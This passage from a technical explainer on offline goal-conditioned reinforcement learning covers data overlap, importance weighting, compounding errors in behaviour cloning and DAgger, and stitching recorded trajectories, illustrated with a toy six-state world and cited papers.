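Yu proves this with two environments that have one state and two actions each. The behaviour policy always takes action 0, which leads to outcome 0 in both environments. Action 1 leads to outcome 0 in the first environment and outcome 1 in the second:

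| | Outcome of action 0 | Outcome of action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0 | 0 |
| Second environment | 0 | 1 |

Both environments produce the same record, in which action 0 always leads to outcome 0. Any method that works only from the record must therefore make the same prediction for action 1 in both environments, and any definite prediction will be wrong in at least one of them. The proof does not depend on the loss function or the type of network, so it applies to planners and value functions as well as goal-conditioned policies.

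The six-state world has the same ambiguity at D. Suppose "left" leads from D to F in one version and from D to E in another. Both versions could have produced the same three recorded trips. If a user at D commands F and the policy goes left, the user reaches F in the first version and E in the second.

Yu also calculates how much reward a method can lose because of the ambiguity. Suppose action 0 earns 1/2 in both environments, while action 1 earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. A method that works only from the record must take action 1 with the same probability p in both. It falls short of the best choice by (1 − p)/2 where action 1 is better and by p/2 where it is worse. The larger of these shortfalls is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Imitating the record means p = 0, which gives a worst-case shortfall of 1/2. A single trial of action 1 would identify the environment and reduce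 the shortfall to zero.

Always taking the untried action also has a worst-case shortfall of 1/2, so in this example the record gives no reason to think that familiar actions are safer. In practice they often are, because the people who chose the recorded actions usually had some reason to avoid the others. This knowledge about the people has to come from outside the record.

Learning the effects of actions from a record therefore requires that every action being compared has a positive probability in each state of interest. Statisticians call this condition *positivity* or *overlap*. Methods that estimate the value of each action and then choose the action with the highest estimate are especially prone to error when the condition fails or nearly fails. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that optimising a goal-conditioned policy can push it towards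 poorly covered actions whose estimated values are wrong. A learner restricted to a fixed dataset cannot try those actions and correct the estimates.

### Rare pairs

A perfect fit would determine the policy's behaviour even on a very rare pair, but real training stops somewhat above the lowest loss. Let Δ be the excess. From the decomposition of the loss, Δ is the sum of ρ(s, g) D(s, g) over all pairs, where D is the policy's divergence from the recorded frequencies. No term is negative, so no single term can exceed the total:

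D(s, g) ≤ Δ / ρ(s, g).

With an excess loss of 0.0001, a pair with probability 0.000001 can have a divergence of up to 100. If the record has only one action for the pair, D is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to that action. The same excess then permits the following:

| Probability of the pair in training | Largest possible divergence | Lowest possible probability of the recorded action |
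|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.000001 | 100 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

In the bottom row, the policy could almost never take the only recorded action and still have a low average loss. Giving that action a probability of 1% would use less than a twentieth of the permitted excess. This is a worst case, and a network that has learned similar pairs well may handle the rare one correctly, but the average loss is not evidence that it does. The bound grows without limit as the probability of the pair approaches zero, and at zero there is no bound.

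More data and a closer fit eventually determine the policy's behaviour for a rare pair, but this can require a very large log. A pair that makes up one transition in a million is missing from about 90% of logs with 100,000 transitions, and from about 5% of logs with three million. Training on a log without the pair is no different from training on data where the pair is impossible.

Statistical theory similarly distinguishes scarce data from absent data. Shirota (2026), in *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap*, studies how well one can estimate the average effect of a treatment when treated people become scarce towards one end of a scale. If the scarcity is mild, a hundred times as much data reduces the best achievable mean squared error about a hundredfold. In one example with more severe scarcity, the same increase reduces it only about sixteenfold. If some range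 contains no treated people, part of the uncertainty remains however large the sample is.

### Why reweighting cannot fill a gap

When some pairs are more common in deployment than in the record, a standard correction is *importance weighting*. It multiplies the loss on each training example by the pair's probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. For the users at B who ask for E nine times in ten instead of half the time, examples of B with E get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and examples of B with C get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Writing ρ′ for the deployment probabilities, the weighted training loss equals the deployment loss:

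Σ ρ(s, g) × [ρ′(s, g) / ρ(s, g)] × ℓ(s, g; π) = Σ ρ′(s, g) ℓ(s, g; π).

The cancellation works only if ρ is positive wherever ρ′ is. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) states the same positivity condition for the inputs of medical prediction models. Every pattern of patient characteristics in the target population must have a positive probability of appearing in the source data. The paper aims to estimate a model's performance in a new population, so a lack of overlap also makes evaluation difficult. If a log has no example of A with goal E, an evaluator cannot use it to determine how often the policy succeeds on that command, whatever weights they choose.

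Suppose users at A command F half the time and E half the time. Importance weighting increases the weight on A with F, but next-state training has no examples of A with E to reweight. A policy that always goes left at A therefore has a weighted loss of zero but fails whenever a user commands E.

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu et al., 2023) proves that this underestimate occurs for every model when the training support does not cover the deployment support, because the weighted loss omits the loss on the missing inputs. The weighted loss is correct for every model when the training support does cover the deployment support.

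Fang and colleagues give an example in which success then depends largely on luck. A classifier has to separate red points from blue ones in a two-by-two grid of squares, and all 200 training points come from the two squares on the left, with red above and blue below. The squares on the right have the same colours in one version of the task and reversed colours in the other. Importance weighting did very well in the first version because the classifier extended its boundary straight across. A classifier that does this in the second version would be right only half the time. They propose fixing this with new data, by adding labelled examples from the missing squares to the training set.

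Where there is overlap, reweighting is useful only because real models fit imperfectly, and the weights determine which of their errors matter most. A perfectly fitted policy would be the same whether a pair's weight is 0.2 or 1.8.

Weighted estimates can be unreliable even where training and deployment data overlap, if the overlap is thin. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) requires the training density to stay above a fixed positive level wherever deployment inputs occur, and notes that weighted estimates become highly variable when that level is low. For example, suppose half of all deployment commands fall in a region that contains only one of 10,000 training examples. That example gets a weight of 5,000 and the others get about 0.5 each, so the weighted average is about as precise as an average of four equally weighted examples. *Mandoline* (2021),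 a paper on evaluating models under distribution shift, includes a synthetic test in which the training and deployment data barely overlapped, and the weighted estimate was sometimes further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

### When a shift in the correct answer is undefined

Some failures on unfamiliar commands cannot be classified as either covariate shift or *concept shift*. Covariate shift leaves the correct output for each input unchanged, while concept shift changes it. Telling them apart requires a correct output from training to compare against, and the training distribution does not define one for an off-support pair.

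Chen and Xia show that missing support undermines a common measure of concept shift, which averages the difference between the training answer and the deployment answer over the deployment inputs. For inputs outside the training support, the training answer can take any value. If 20% of deployment commands are outside the support, the average training probability of "left" over all commands can lie anywhere in a range of width 0.2, and every value in that range is equally consistent with the training distribution. Error bounds that rely on this measure are loose and cannot be estimated from samples.

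"Correct" can also mean "reaches the goal". In that sense, "right" is the correct first action at A with goal E, and it was also correct when the trips were recorded, so there is no concept shift. But the training target is the frequency of recorded actions, which is undefined here because the data contain no actions for A with goal E.

Chen and Xia propose a replacement that compares the answer at each deployment input mainly with the answers at nearby training inputs. This gives a definite number even without overlap, but the number depends on which inputs count as near. After next-state training, the only recorded goals at A are B and F. If E counts as close to B, the measure compares "right" with "right" and shows no shift. If E counts as close to F, it compares "right" with "left" and shows a complete shift, although the world has not changed.

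## How does a trained policy drift into states it never saw?

A policy's actions determine which states it reaches next, so one mistake can take it to a state that is not in the data. Suppose later-state relabelling has trained the policy on the two pairs it needs to get from D to E in the six-state world, D with E and B with E. When a user commands E at D, the policy goes right to B, where the recorded action for E is "left". If the fit is slightly imperfect and the policy goes right again, it arrives at C. The record has no action at C, so training does not determine what the policy does from then on.

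As shown earlier, a policy could not drift into states missing from the data if moves were deterministic and it fit the data perfectly. Real policies make some errors, and their error rate on the data does not measure how much each error will reduce performance.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car. A human driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking a moment later, so a network that receives the previous action as an input can predict most recorded actions by repeating it. In deployment, the previous action is the network's own. If it brakes by mistake, its next input shows a braking car, so it brakes again. Earlier researchers had attributed this failure to confounding, but Spencer and colleagues found no unrecorded variable in the experiments that led to that conclusion. They attribute the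 failure to limited data and models that cannot represent the driver's policy.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much such feedback can cost. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the policy's average error rate in the states that the demonstrator visits. If J is the expected total cost, π the trained policy and π* the demonstrator's, then

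J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the demonstrator, where its errors are rare. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After a mistake the policy may be anywhere, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss on every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected cost would be 0.1. Doubling T to 200 raises the bound to 40, while the expected cost without compounding rises only to 0.2.

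A policy can lose this much. Suppose it runs for T = 100 steps, errs 10% of the time on the first step, never errs on the demonstrator's later states, and cannot recover from a first mistake. Its average error rate is ε = 0.1/100 = 0.001, and it loses all 100 steps a tenth of the time, for an average loss of 10 steps. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps instead, a policy that never recovers loses about 4.9 steps on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a similar case from sequence prediction, where the model's last output becomes its next input. The formula it gives yields about 4.7 mistakes for the same ε and T.

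A policy that quickly returns to states in the data loses far less than one that does not. With the same error rate of 0.001, one policy can therefore lose 0.1 and another 10, depending on what they do in states outside the data.

### A milder bound and its premise

Yu's bound on the same kind of error looks much less alarming. Suppose two policies choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever has happened so far. Then they agree on all T actions with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. If a score between 0 and 1 rates the whole trajectory, their expected scores differ by at most

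1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε.

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the left side is 0.095.

Much of the difference from T²ε comes from the units. Yu scores the whole trajectory once, by whether the robot reached the goal. Ross and Bagnell allow a penalty of up to 1 on every step. In their units, Yu's 0.095 becomes 9.5, close to their 10. If only final success counts, Ross and Bagnell's premise alone limits the drop in success rate to Tε, or ten percentage points, compared with a demonstrator on the same task.

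A more important difference is in the premises. Ross and Bagnell assume a low average error in the demonstrator's states. Yu assumes a low error "at every history that may be reached by either policy", where a history is everything the policy has received so far, including the goal. Yu compares two trained policies, which could make the same mistake, reach the same history absent from the data, and then act differently.

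If a policy had a 0.001 chance of departing from the demonstrator's action at every history it could reach, it would make only 0.1 wrong actions in 100 steps on average, because an early mistake would not make later ones more likely. Training data alone cannot establish that the error rate is this low everywhere, because a low training loss guarantees little at rare histories and nothing at histories missing from the data. That requires either testing the policy at those histories or assuming something about how the network behaves there.

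### When imitation avoids quadratic growth

Plain behaviour cloning often works well in practice despite the quadratic bound. Spencer and colleagues argue that this depends on whether the model can represent the demonstrator's policy. If it can, enough data drives ε to zero, and T²ε with it. They found that behaviour cloning performed well on the field's common benchmarks, and concluded that these benchmarks are too easy to show how errors compound on real robots.

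If the model cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, ε stays above zero however much data there is. How much task loss this adds depends on whether the demonstrator also visited the states the trained policy reaches. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the trained policy visits a state and how often the demonstrator did. Let u be the most task loss that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Spencer and colleagues show that the trained policy's total task loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With C = 5 and u = 1, the bound in the earlier example is 0.5 instead of 10.

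When C is finite, Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to find out which states it visits, then correcting the loss on the existing demonstrations to suit those states. This reduces the growth to Tε without new demonstrations. They speculate that moderate values of C are common in practice. If the policy reaches a state that the demonstrator never visited, C is infinite and the method fails for the same reason that importance weighting cannot make up for missing data. For a goal-conditioned policy, the ratio has to cover state-goal pairs, so a single reachable off-support pair makes it infinite.

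*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid quadratic growth without a simulator. The result requires a deterministic demonstrator, a model class that contains the demonstrator's policy, and the same parameters at every step.

The last condition matters because T²ε treats ε as fixed, although longer demonstrations also contain more training examples. If one network chooses every action, a T-step demonstration gives it T examples. For a fixed number of demonstrations, ε then falls roughly as 1/T, so T²ε grows only linearly with T. Going from 100 steps to 200 would halve ε from 0.001 to 0.0005 and raise the bound from 10 to 20, instead of to 40. With separate parameters for each step, the extra examples do not reduce ε in this way, and the bound can again grow quadratically.

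Next-state training uses the same logarithmic loss but often fails to meet the other conditions. The recorded actions for a given state and goal can vary even if each operator acted deterministically. Foster and colleagues obtain weaker guarantees for random demonstrators and for models that cannot represent the demonstrator. The second case is hard to rule out. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) starts from the observation that a learner often cannot imitate the expert perfectly, however much data it has.

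### Continuous actions

Ross and Bagnell's error rate is of little use when actions are continuous, because a trained policy almost never outputs exactly the right number. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with the task of learning an unknown function with limited slope from n noise-free examples. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but in the worst case the chance of an exact match is zero for every n. The error rate is then 1, and for T = 100 the quadratic bound is 10,000, even though the total loss on the task can be at most 100. Foster and colleagues' analysis has the same difficulty, since it also relies on matching the demonstrator's actions exactly.

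When errors are measured by size instead, they can grow faster than quadratically with the number of steps, T. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the error in deployment is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error on the demonstrator's states, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. One would expect these tasks to be easy, because disturbances die out quickly both when nobody acts and when the demonstrator does.

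A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let x be the deviation from the intended path and a the steering action. The next deviation is 0.5x + a in one world and 0.5x − a in the other. A demonstrator who knows which world it is steers −0.9x in the first and +0.9x in the second, so in both worlds the next deviation is −0.4x, which is smaller in size. But using the first rule in the second world makes the next deviation 1.4x, and a deviation of 0.01 grows to more than 8 in twenty steps. If the demonstrator never left the path, the log contains only zeros for x and a, which are consistent with both worlds.

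In this simple version, the learner could stay safe by never steering. Simchowitz and colleagues rule this out by making the demonstrator steer in a way that a passive policy would imitate badly. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the data then amplifies deviations in at least one of the possible worlds. The result applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as it outputs a smooth policy with the same amount of randomness in every state.

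More complicated policies can avoid this problem. In a simulation of one of these tasks, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which samples its actions from a generative model, did better. Action chunking, where the policy executes four or eight actions before observing the state again, improved it further. Taking random actions, or none, caused larger errors at first but eventually smaller ones than any trained policy, because the system damped the disturbances by itself.

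Action chunking depends on the system damping deviations on its own. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that robot arms typically do this only when the actions specify where the gripper should go and a lower-level controller moves the joints. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in systems where deviations grow by themselves, no algorithm that learns only from the demonstrator's ordinary trajectories can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

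Data that covers a wider range of states can prevent this drift, even with plain cloning. One way to get such data is to add noise to the demonstrator's actions in some trajectories, so that the demonstrations include small deviations and the corrections that follow. For next-state training, the log must then contain the noisy action the robot executed rather than the one the demonstrator intended, since the executed action produced the next state.

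### Drift without a mistake

People who command a goal-conditioned policy can change which states it visits even if it never takes a wrong action. Let ρ(g) be the share of trips with goal g, and let d(s | g) be how often the policy visits state s on those trips. Its overall rate of visits to s is

d(s) = Σ_g ρ(g) d(s | g).

Tennenholtz and colleagues use this average for contexts, such as different kinds of patient, and distinguish the mix of contexts in the expert's data from the mix in deployment. If we replace contexts with goals, changing the mix of goals ρ changes d(s) even though the policy stays the same. The exception described earlier, in which commanding next states in their recorded proportions reproduces the recorded behaviour, holds only if those proportions stay the same.

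For example, suppose 99% of a warehouse robot's recorded trips went to the front shelves and 1% to a back room. Each trip takes 100 steps, all in one area. The trained policy errs on 0.05% of steps at the front and 5% in the back room, so its average error rate on the data is about 0.1%. If users start sending the robot to the back room half the time, the average rises to about 2.5%, and the share of trips with at least one mistake rises from about 6% to 52%.

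This is ordinary covariate shift. The ε in the quadratic bound came from the recorded mix of goals, so it no longer applies. In Spencer and colleagues' terms, C is 50 for the back room before the policy makes any mistake. Foster and colleagues' guarantee also compares the policy with the demonstrator on the demonstrated task, so it does not cover a new mix of goals.

A different choice of goals can also take a perfect policy to a state where the record stops. In the six-state world, suppose a user commands F when the policy is at A. The policy correctly goes left to F, where the recorded trip ended. If the user then commands B, the policy must act even though the data contain no action from F.

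### Asking an expert about the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm collects the missing examples from an expert. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then acts, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each state it visits. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats. In early rounds, the expert may take control on a random fraction of steps, so that a poor policy does not fill the data with irrelevant states.

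The expert's answers make it possible to measure and reduce the error in states that the learner itself reaches. If ε is the average error rate there, Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u is again the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The proof imagines the learner handing control to the expert after some number of steps. Moving the handover one step later replaces one expert action with one learner action, in a state that the learner reached. The two actions differ with average probability ε, and a difference costs at most u. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes T such changes.

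With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.1 if u = 1, but it returns to 10 if u = 100. DAgger therefore helps most when an expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. If a robot has dropped a glass, for example, even the best later actions may not complete the task. The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and it holds for the best policy from those rounds, which may not be the last.

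Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear model learned to steer from small images. More laps of ordinary demonstrations did not improve the model, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. DAgger added about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds the kart stopped falling off the track.

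In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy trained only on the expert's demonstrations often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in. With DAgger, the policy encountered those positions during training, was given the right actions for them and learned to get free.

These gains are compatible with Foster and colleagues' finding that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying an expert cannot improve on cloning's worst-case guarantee. That finding assumes the model can represent the expert, which was probably not true in either game. The models were linear, and the Mario expert could also read the game's internal state and simulate future moves exactly.

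DAgger needs an expert who can say which action to take in any state the learner reaches. Spencer and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings, because a person has to choose actions quickly without seeing their effects. For a goal-conditioned policy, the expert must choose actions based on the commanded goal as well as the state, and those choices cover only the goals that people commanded during training.

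At A with goal E, for instance, the policy has no training example and might go left to F. A DAgger expert would label this pair "right", adding the missing example. After retraining, the policy would go right to B, where it already has a training example for E. Ghosh and colleagues' loop has no expert, so it would relabel the same mistake as a correct example of going left to reach F, which the record already contains. It would get an example for A with goal E only if the policy happened to reach E from A on a later trip.

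## Can recorded steps be joined into routes nobody took?

An algorithm can join recorded steps into a route that nobody took if each state captures everything that affects what happens next. The six-state log contains both moves needed to get from A to E, so it determines the route. But next-state training and later-state relabelling still leave open which action to take at A.

Researchers call this joining of pieces from different trajectories *stitching*. Whether a policy can do it depends on the algorithm, and sometimes on luck.

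### What the transitions determine

With an endless log and no hidden influences on the actions, the recorded transitions fix T(s′ | s, a) for every state and action that occur together. *Dynamic programming* turns these probabilities into routes by working backwards from the goal. Let V(s, g) score how well a policy can do from s with goal g if it uses only recorded actions. Set V(g, g) to 1, and set V to 0 in any other state that has no recorded action. Everywhere else, require

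V(s, g) = γ max_a Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) V(s′, g).

The maximum runs over the actions recorded in s, and γ is a discount slightly below 1, which gives shorter routes a higher score.

Take γ = 0.9 and goal E. At B, going left reaches E in one step, so V(B, E) is 0.9. At A, going right leads to B and scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while going left leads to F and scores 0. A policy that picks the highest score goes right at A and left at B. Repeating the calculation for every goal settles nine of the 30 pairs:

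| Method | Pairs settled | Pairs it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state training | 5 | A–B, A–F, B–C, B–E, D–B |
| Later-state relabelling | 7 | A–C, D–E |
| Dynamic programming | 9 | A–E, D–C |

The other 21 pairs stay open. Fifteen of them start at C, E or F, where the record contains no actions. Reaching the goal in the remaining six, such as B with goal F, would require leaving one of those three states or making the untried move left from D.

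Even a settled pair may have a shorter route than the one in the log. For example, when the goal is E, moving left at D is untried and might be shorter than the recorded route. At A, the log contains both actions and neither leads straight to E, so no untried action could shorten the route from A to E.

Dynamic programming also removes the incoherence described earlier, in which a policy avoids plans that its predecessors often carried out badly. In the mountain race, ignoring the discount, it gives the forest a value of 3/4 and the ridge a value of 1, because the ridge's value is computed for a runner who takes the right branch at the next fork.

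The condition on states is easy to violate. Suppose the door between B and E opens only for a robot that picked up a key at D, and the log does not record the key. Every recorded trip that goes left at B reaches E, but a robot that comes from A finds the door locked. If the log recorded the key, "B with the key" and "B without it" would be different states, and the trips would not meet.

Algorithms often learn these scores without first working out T. *Temporal difference learning* moves the estimate for one state towards γ times the current estimate for the next state. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called *bootstrapping*, and it lets the data about B from trip 2 change the estimate for A. *Monte Carlo* methods instead use what happened later in the same trip. Neither of the trips that left A went on to E, so an exact Monte Carlo estimate gives both actions at A a score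 of zero.

### Why the supervised objective misses the join

Ghugare and colleagues point out that "stitching" covers several abilities, such as finding a good path that is rare in the record or improving on the behaviour policy over several rounds. They study a third ability, connecting a state and a goal that no recorded trip connected. Even an endless log would not contain the missing pair, so this ability, unlike the first, is not a matter of using data efficiently.

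Their lemma concerns the averaged policy described earlier, which chooses actions in the proportions recorded for the current state. This policy visits every state as often as the recorded trips do, but it can produce different pairs of states and goals.

In the five-state example mentioned earlier, one behaviour policy goes from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and the other goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. At state 3, the averaged policy goes to state 4 half the time and to state 5 half the time, so half of its trips from state 2 end at state 4, though no recorded trip from state 2 does. Ghugare and colleagues define *combinatorial generalisation* as doing about as well on the averaged policy's state-goal pairs as on the recorded ones. The usual guarantees for supervised learning don't cover this, because they assume test examples come from the training distribution.

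The same problem arises when the policy's target is an amount of reward instead of a goal state. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, describe a world with two starting states that can both lead to a middle state. In recorded trips from the first start, the choice in the middle is always bad and the reward is 0. In those from the second start, the choice is good and the reward is 1. If a user at the first start asks for a reward of 1, the trained policy is undefined, even with infinite data. Asking for 0 at the start and switching to 1 in the middle would work half the time, because only half of the recorded trips from the first start reach the middle.

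That trick fails if the policy also receives its history, because no trip from the first start earned the reward. This matters for the *Decision Transformer*, a widely used design that predicts each action from the target and a sequence of past states and actions. If such a policy happens to make the right first move from A towards E in the six-state world, it reaches B with goal E. A policy without memory would have training data for that situation, but this one also receives the fact that it came from A, so it has another combination that the data never contained.

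Learning from whole trips also takes a lot of data when the desired trip is possible but rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic world with four states and two actions in which return-conditioned training needs on the order of 10^(H/2) trips, where H is the number of steps per trip. For 20-step trips, that is about ten billion. Dynamic programming needs only enough examples of the eight combinations of state and action, because it can assemble the good trip from separate steps.

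Dynamic programming's advantage is less reliable with neural networks and small datasets. On 25 recorded trajectories of people manipulating a pen with a robot hand, return-conditioned policies could beat dynamic programming methods. With 5,000 expert trajectories, dynamic programming's performance recovered. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the difference to data coverage and the instability of current algorithms.

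### Successes that do not show stitching

A policy can pass a stitching test without combining parts of different recorded routes. In the standard maze data that Ghugare and colleagues examined, the test starts and goals came from regions similar to those in the recording, so most test pairs were already in the data. The direction of travel also depended largely on location. Along the top row of the smallest maze, for instance, the recorded agent always moved right, so a policy could do well there without using the goal.

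Their new datasets remove both shortcuts. Each behaviour policy stays in its own region of the maze, with a small overlap between regions, and travels between random points so that it crosses the same corridor in both directions. The tests require trips from one region to another. They trained a Decision Transformer and a plain feed-forward policy on this data, and both performed poorly. Ten times more data and additional layers brought almost no improvement in this setting.

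Neither policy failed every time, and smaller experiments suggest why. Ghugare and colleagues trained ten transformers that differed only in random seed on data from a five-state world. Three reached the new goal. They had learned to go up in the starting state whatever the goal, while the other seven had learned to go right for that goal whatever the state. Both rules fit the data. When the researchers made the correct action in the starting state depend on the goal, all ten failed. In a seven-state version, all ten succeeded before this change and none did after it.

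A network can't learn the first of these rules in the six-state world, because the record contains both actions at A, but it can learn the second. Under next-state training, the only example with goal E is "left" at B, so a network that uses only the goal would output "left" at A, which leads to F.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a similar effect with a point moving around a wall. Some recorded trips went up from the starting area, and others went from the left side to the target. A return-conditioned policy without memory did almost as well as dynamic programming, apparently by joining the two kinds of trip. When the researchers added trips that went right from the starting area, the policy failed. Its earlier success had come from imitating the usual behaviour at the start, which happened to lead somewhere useful. The Decision Transformer failed on both datasets, as expected from the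 argument about history.

### Adding the missing examples

Ghugare and colleagues' remedy is to create training examples that cross from one trajectory to another. They first sort all recorded states into groups of nearby states. For a training example with state s, action a and goal g, their algorithm then does the following with probability one half:

1. Pick a random recorded state w from the same group as g.
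2. Pick a random later state g̃ from the trajectory that contains w.
3. Replace the goal g with g̃ and train on the same action as before.

In the six-state world, one example is "right" at A with goal B. B also occurs in trip 2, where E comes later, so the algorithm can produce "right" at A with goal E. In the same way, it can change the goal of "right" at D from B to C. Dynamic programming added the same two pairs.

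Each recorded trajectory follows one behaviour policy throughout, while the averaged policy in effect draws a new one at every step. Ghugare and colleagues prove that allowing more switches between behaviour policies never removes a goal from the set a trajectory can reach, and may add some. Their augmentation approximates trajectories with one switch, so it can still miss a route that needs pieces of three recorded trajectories.

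The approximation depends on a smoothness assumption. If w is close to g, then every behaviour policy must have a similar probability of reaching either of them after action a:

| p(g | s, a) − p(w | s, a) | ≤ L × distance(g, w),

where L is a constant that limits how fast the probability can change. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall can violate this. If the grouping put F together with B, the algorithm could turn "left" at A with goal F into "left" at A with goal E, and training would then teach the policy to walk into a state with no recorded exit.

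The augmentation improved the feed-forward policy in five of the six mazes, even though it measured distance crudely, as a straight line between state vectors. It also helped on image-based tasks. In one of these, two behaviour policies had each collected one key, and the test required both. Gains across the experiments reached a factor of 2.5.

### Asking for the best chance of success

Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, give the policy an extra input instead of changing the goals. The input is an estimate of how likely an action is to reach the goal. During training, the policy receives the estimate for the recorded action. In deployment, a second output of the model predicts the highest estimate that any recorded action in that state could have. The policy receives this prediction with the state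 and the goal, and returns an action consistent with a high chance of success.

Lei and colleagues predict the highest value using a lopsided squared error, which has weight m when the prediction is too low and 1 − m when it is too high. With m = 0.5, the best prediction is the average value. As m approaches 1, the best prediction approaches the largest value among the actions in the dataset. They emphasise that this need not be the largest value available in the world, because the method does not evaluate untried actions.

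Their explanation uses an example like the six-state world. Going up from the start leads to a junction, from which one trip reached the goal and another did not. They assign going up a 1/2 chance of reaching the goal and the alternative a chance of 0, so a policy given the value 1/2 goes up. But 1/2 is the success rate of the averaged policy, and computing it requires joining the trip from the start to the trip that reached the goal. Their estimator is a generative model trained to predict later states from the same trajectory. No recorded trip from the start reached the goal, so a perfect fit would give both actions a probability of zero. When the method stitches, something other than its training objective must connect the trips, such as the way the generative model treats similar states.

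On the point mazes of Ghugare and colleagues, the method of Lei and colleagues beat both the original policies and the augmentation. Lei and colleagues also report total scores for six standard ant mazes, which a simulated four-legged robot must navigate for a maximum of 100 points each. The Decision Transformer scored 126.3, their method 316.4, and implicit Q-learning, which does bootstrap, 432.0. In the two largest mazes, the Decision Transformer scored zero, their method 38.2 and 30.2, and implicit Q-learning about 53 in each. Most test pairs in the standard maze data were already in the recordings, so these totals probably also reflect abilities other than connecting new pairs.

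*QHyer* (2026) conditions the policy on value estimates obtained without bootstrapping, and its policy crosses several recorded regions of an ant maze to reach the goal. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates intermediate goals for a policy to follow. Its method beat policies without such goals in most of its stitching tests, but a value-based method did better on some of the ant and humanoid mazes. The paper attributes that advantage to bootstrapping. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes stitching as the central limitation of the Decision Transformer.

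### Stitching without bootstrapping

Bortkiewicz and colleagues question whether bootstrapping makes stitching work in practice. In the textbook account, trajectories cross at a shared state, as trips 1 and 2 do at B. Such crossings become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room almost never does. In most realistic tasks, a learner therefore has to treat similar but not identical states as a meeting point, whichever algorithm it uses.

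The experiments used the box-carrying world introduced earlier and withheld combinations in two ways. In *Quarters*, described earlier, the agent trains on adjacent quarters of the grid and is tested on diagonal ones, which two familiar moves in a row would solve. In *Few-to-Many*, some boxes are already on their targets during training, but none are in the test. No single recorded waypoint connects the test start with the test goal, so the agent has to generalise further to combine what it learned.

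The tasks also differ in whether the new route stays within the states seen in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test *closed* if every solution can stay within those states, and *open* if an efficient solution is likely to leave them. Few-to-Many is closed, because the state does not show the targets and the agent has seen the boxes in all the relevant positions. Quarters is open, because an agent may carry one box straight to the diagonal quarter while the others are still at the start.

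The Quarters experiment, on a six-by-six grid, compared a deep Q-network, which bootstraps, with two Monte Carlo methods, contrastive reinforcement learning and C-learning. With one box, the Q-network was nearly perfect in training and testing, while both Monte Carlo methods did much worse in testing. The Q-network's test performance also fell as boxes were added, reaching 0% with four.

A count of box positions helps explain the decline. If agents carry boxes only between adjacent quarters, all the boxes stay within some pair of adjacent quarters throughout training. The share of arrangements with this property falls quickly:

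| Boxes | Possible arrangements | Share within two adjacent quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 630 | 74% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 41% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 20% |

Even with four boxes, an agent could stay among familiar arrangements by first moving all the boxes to an adjacent quarter. Bortkiewicz and colleagues watched the agents and found that a larger share of failures came from unfamiliar states as they added boxes. Bootstrapping can find the value of a route through recorded states, but it does not by itself stop the agent from leaving them.

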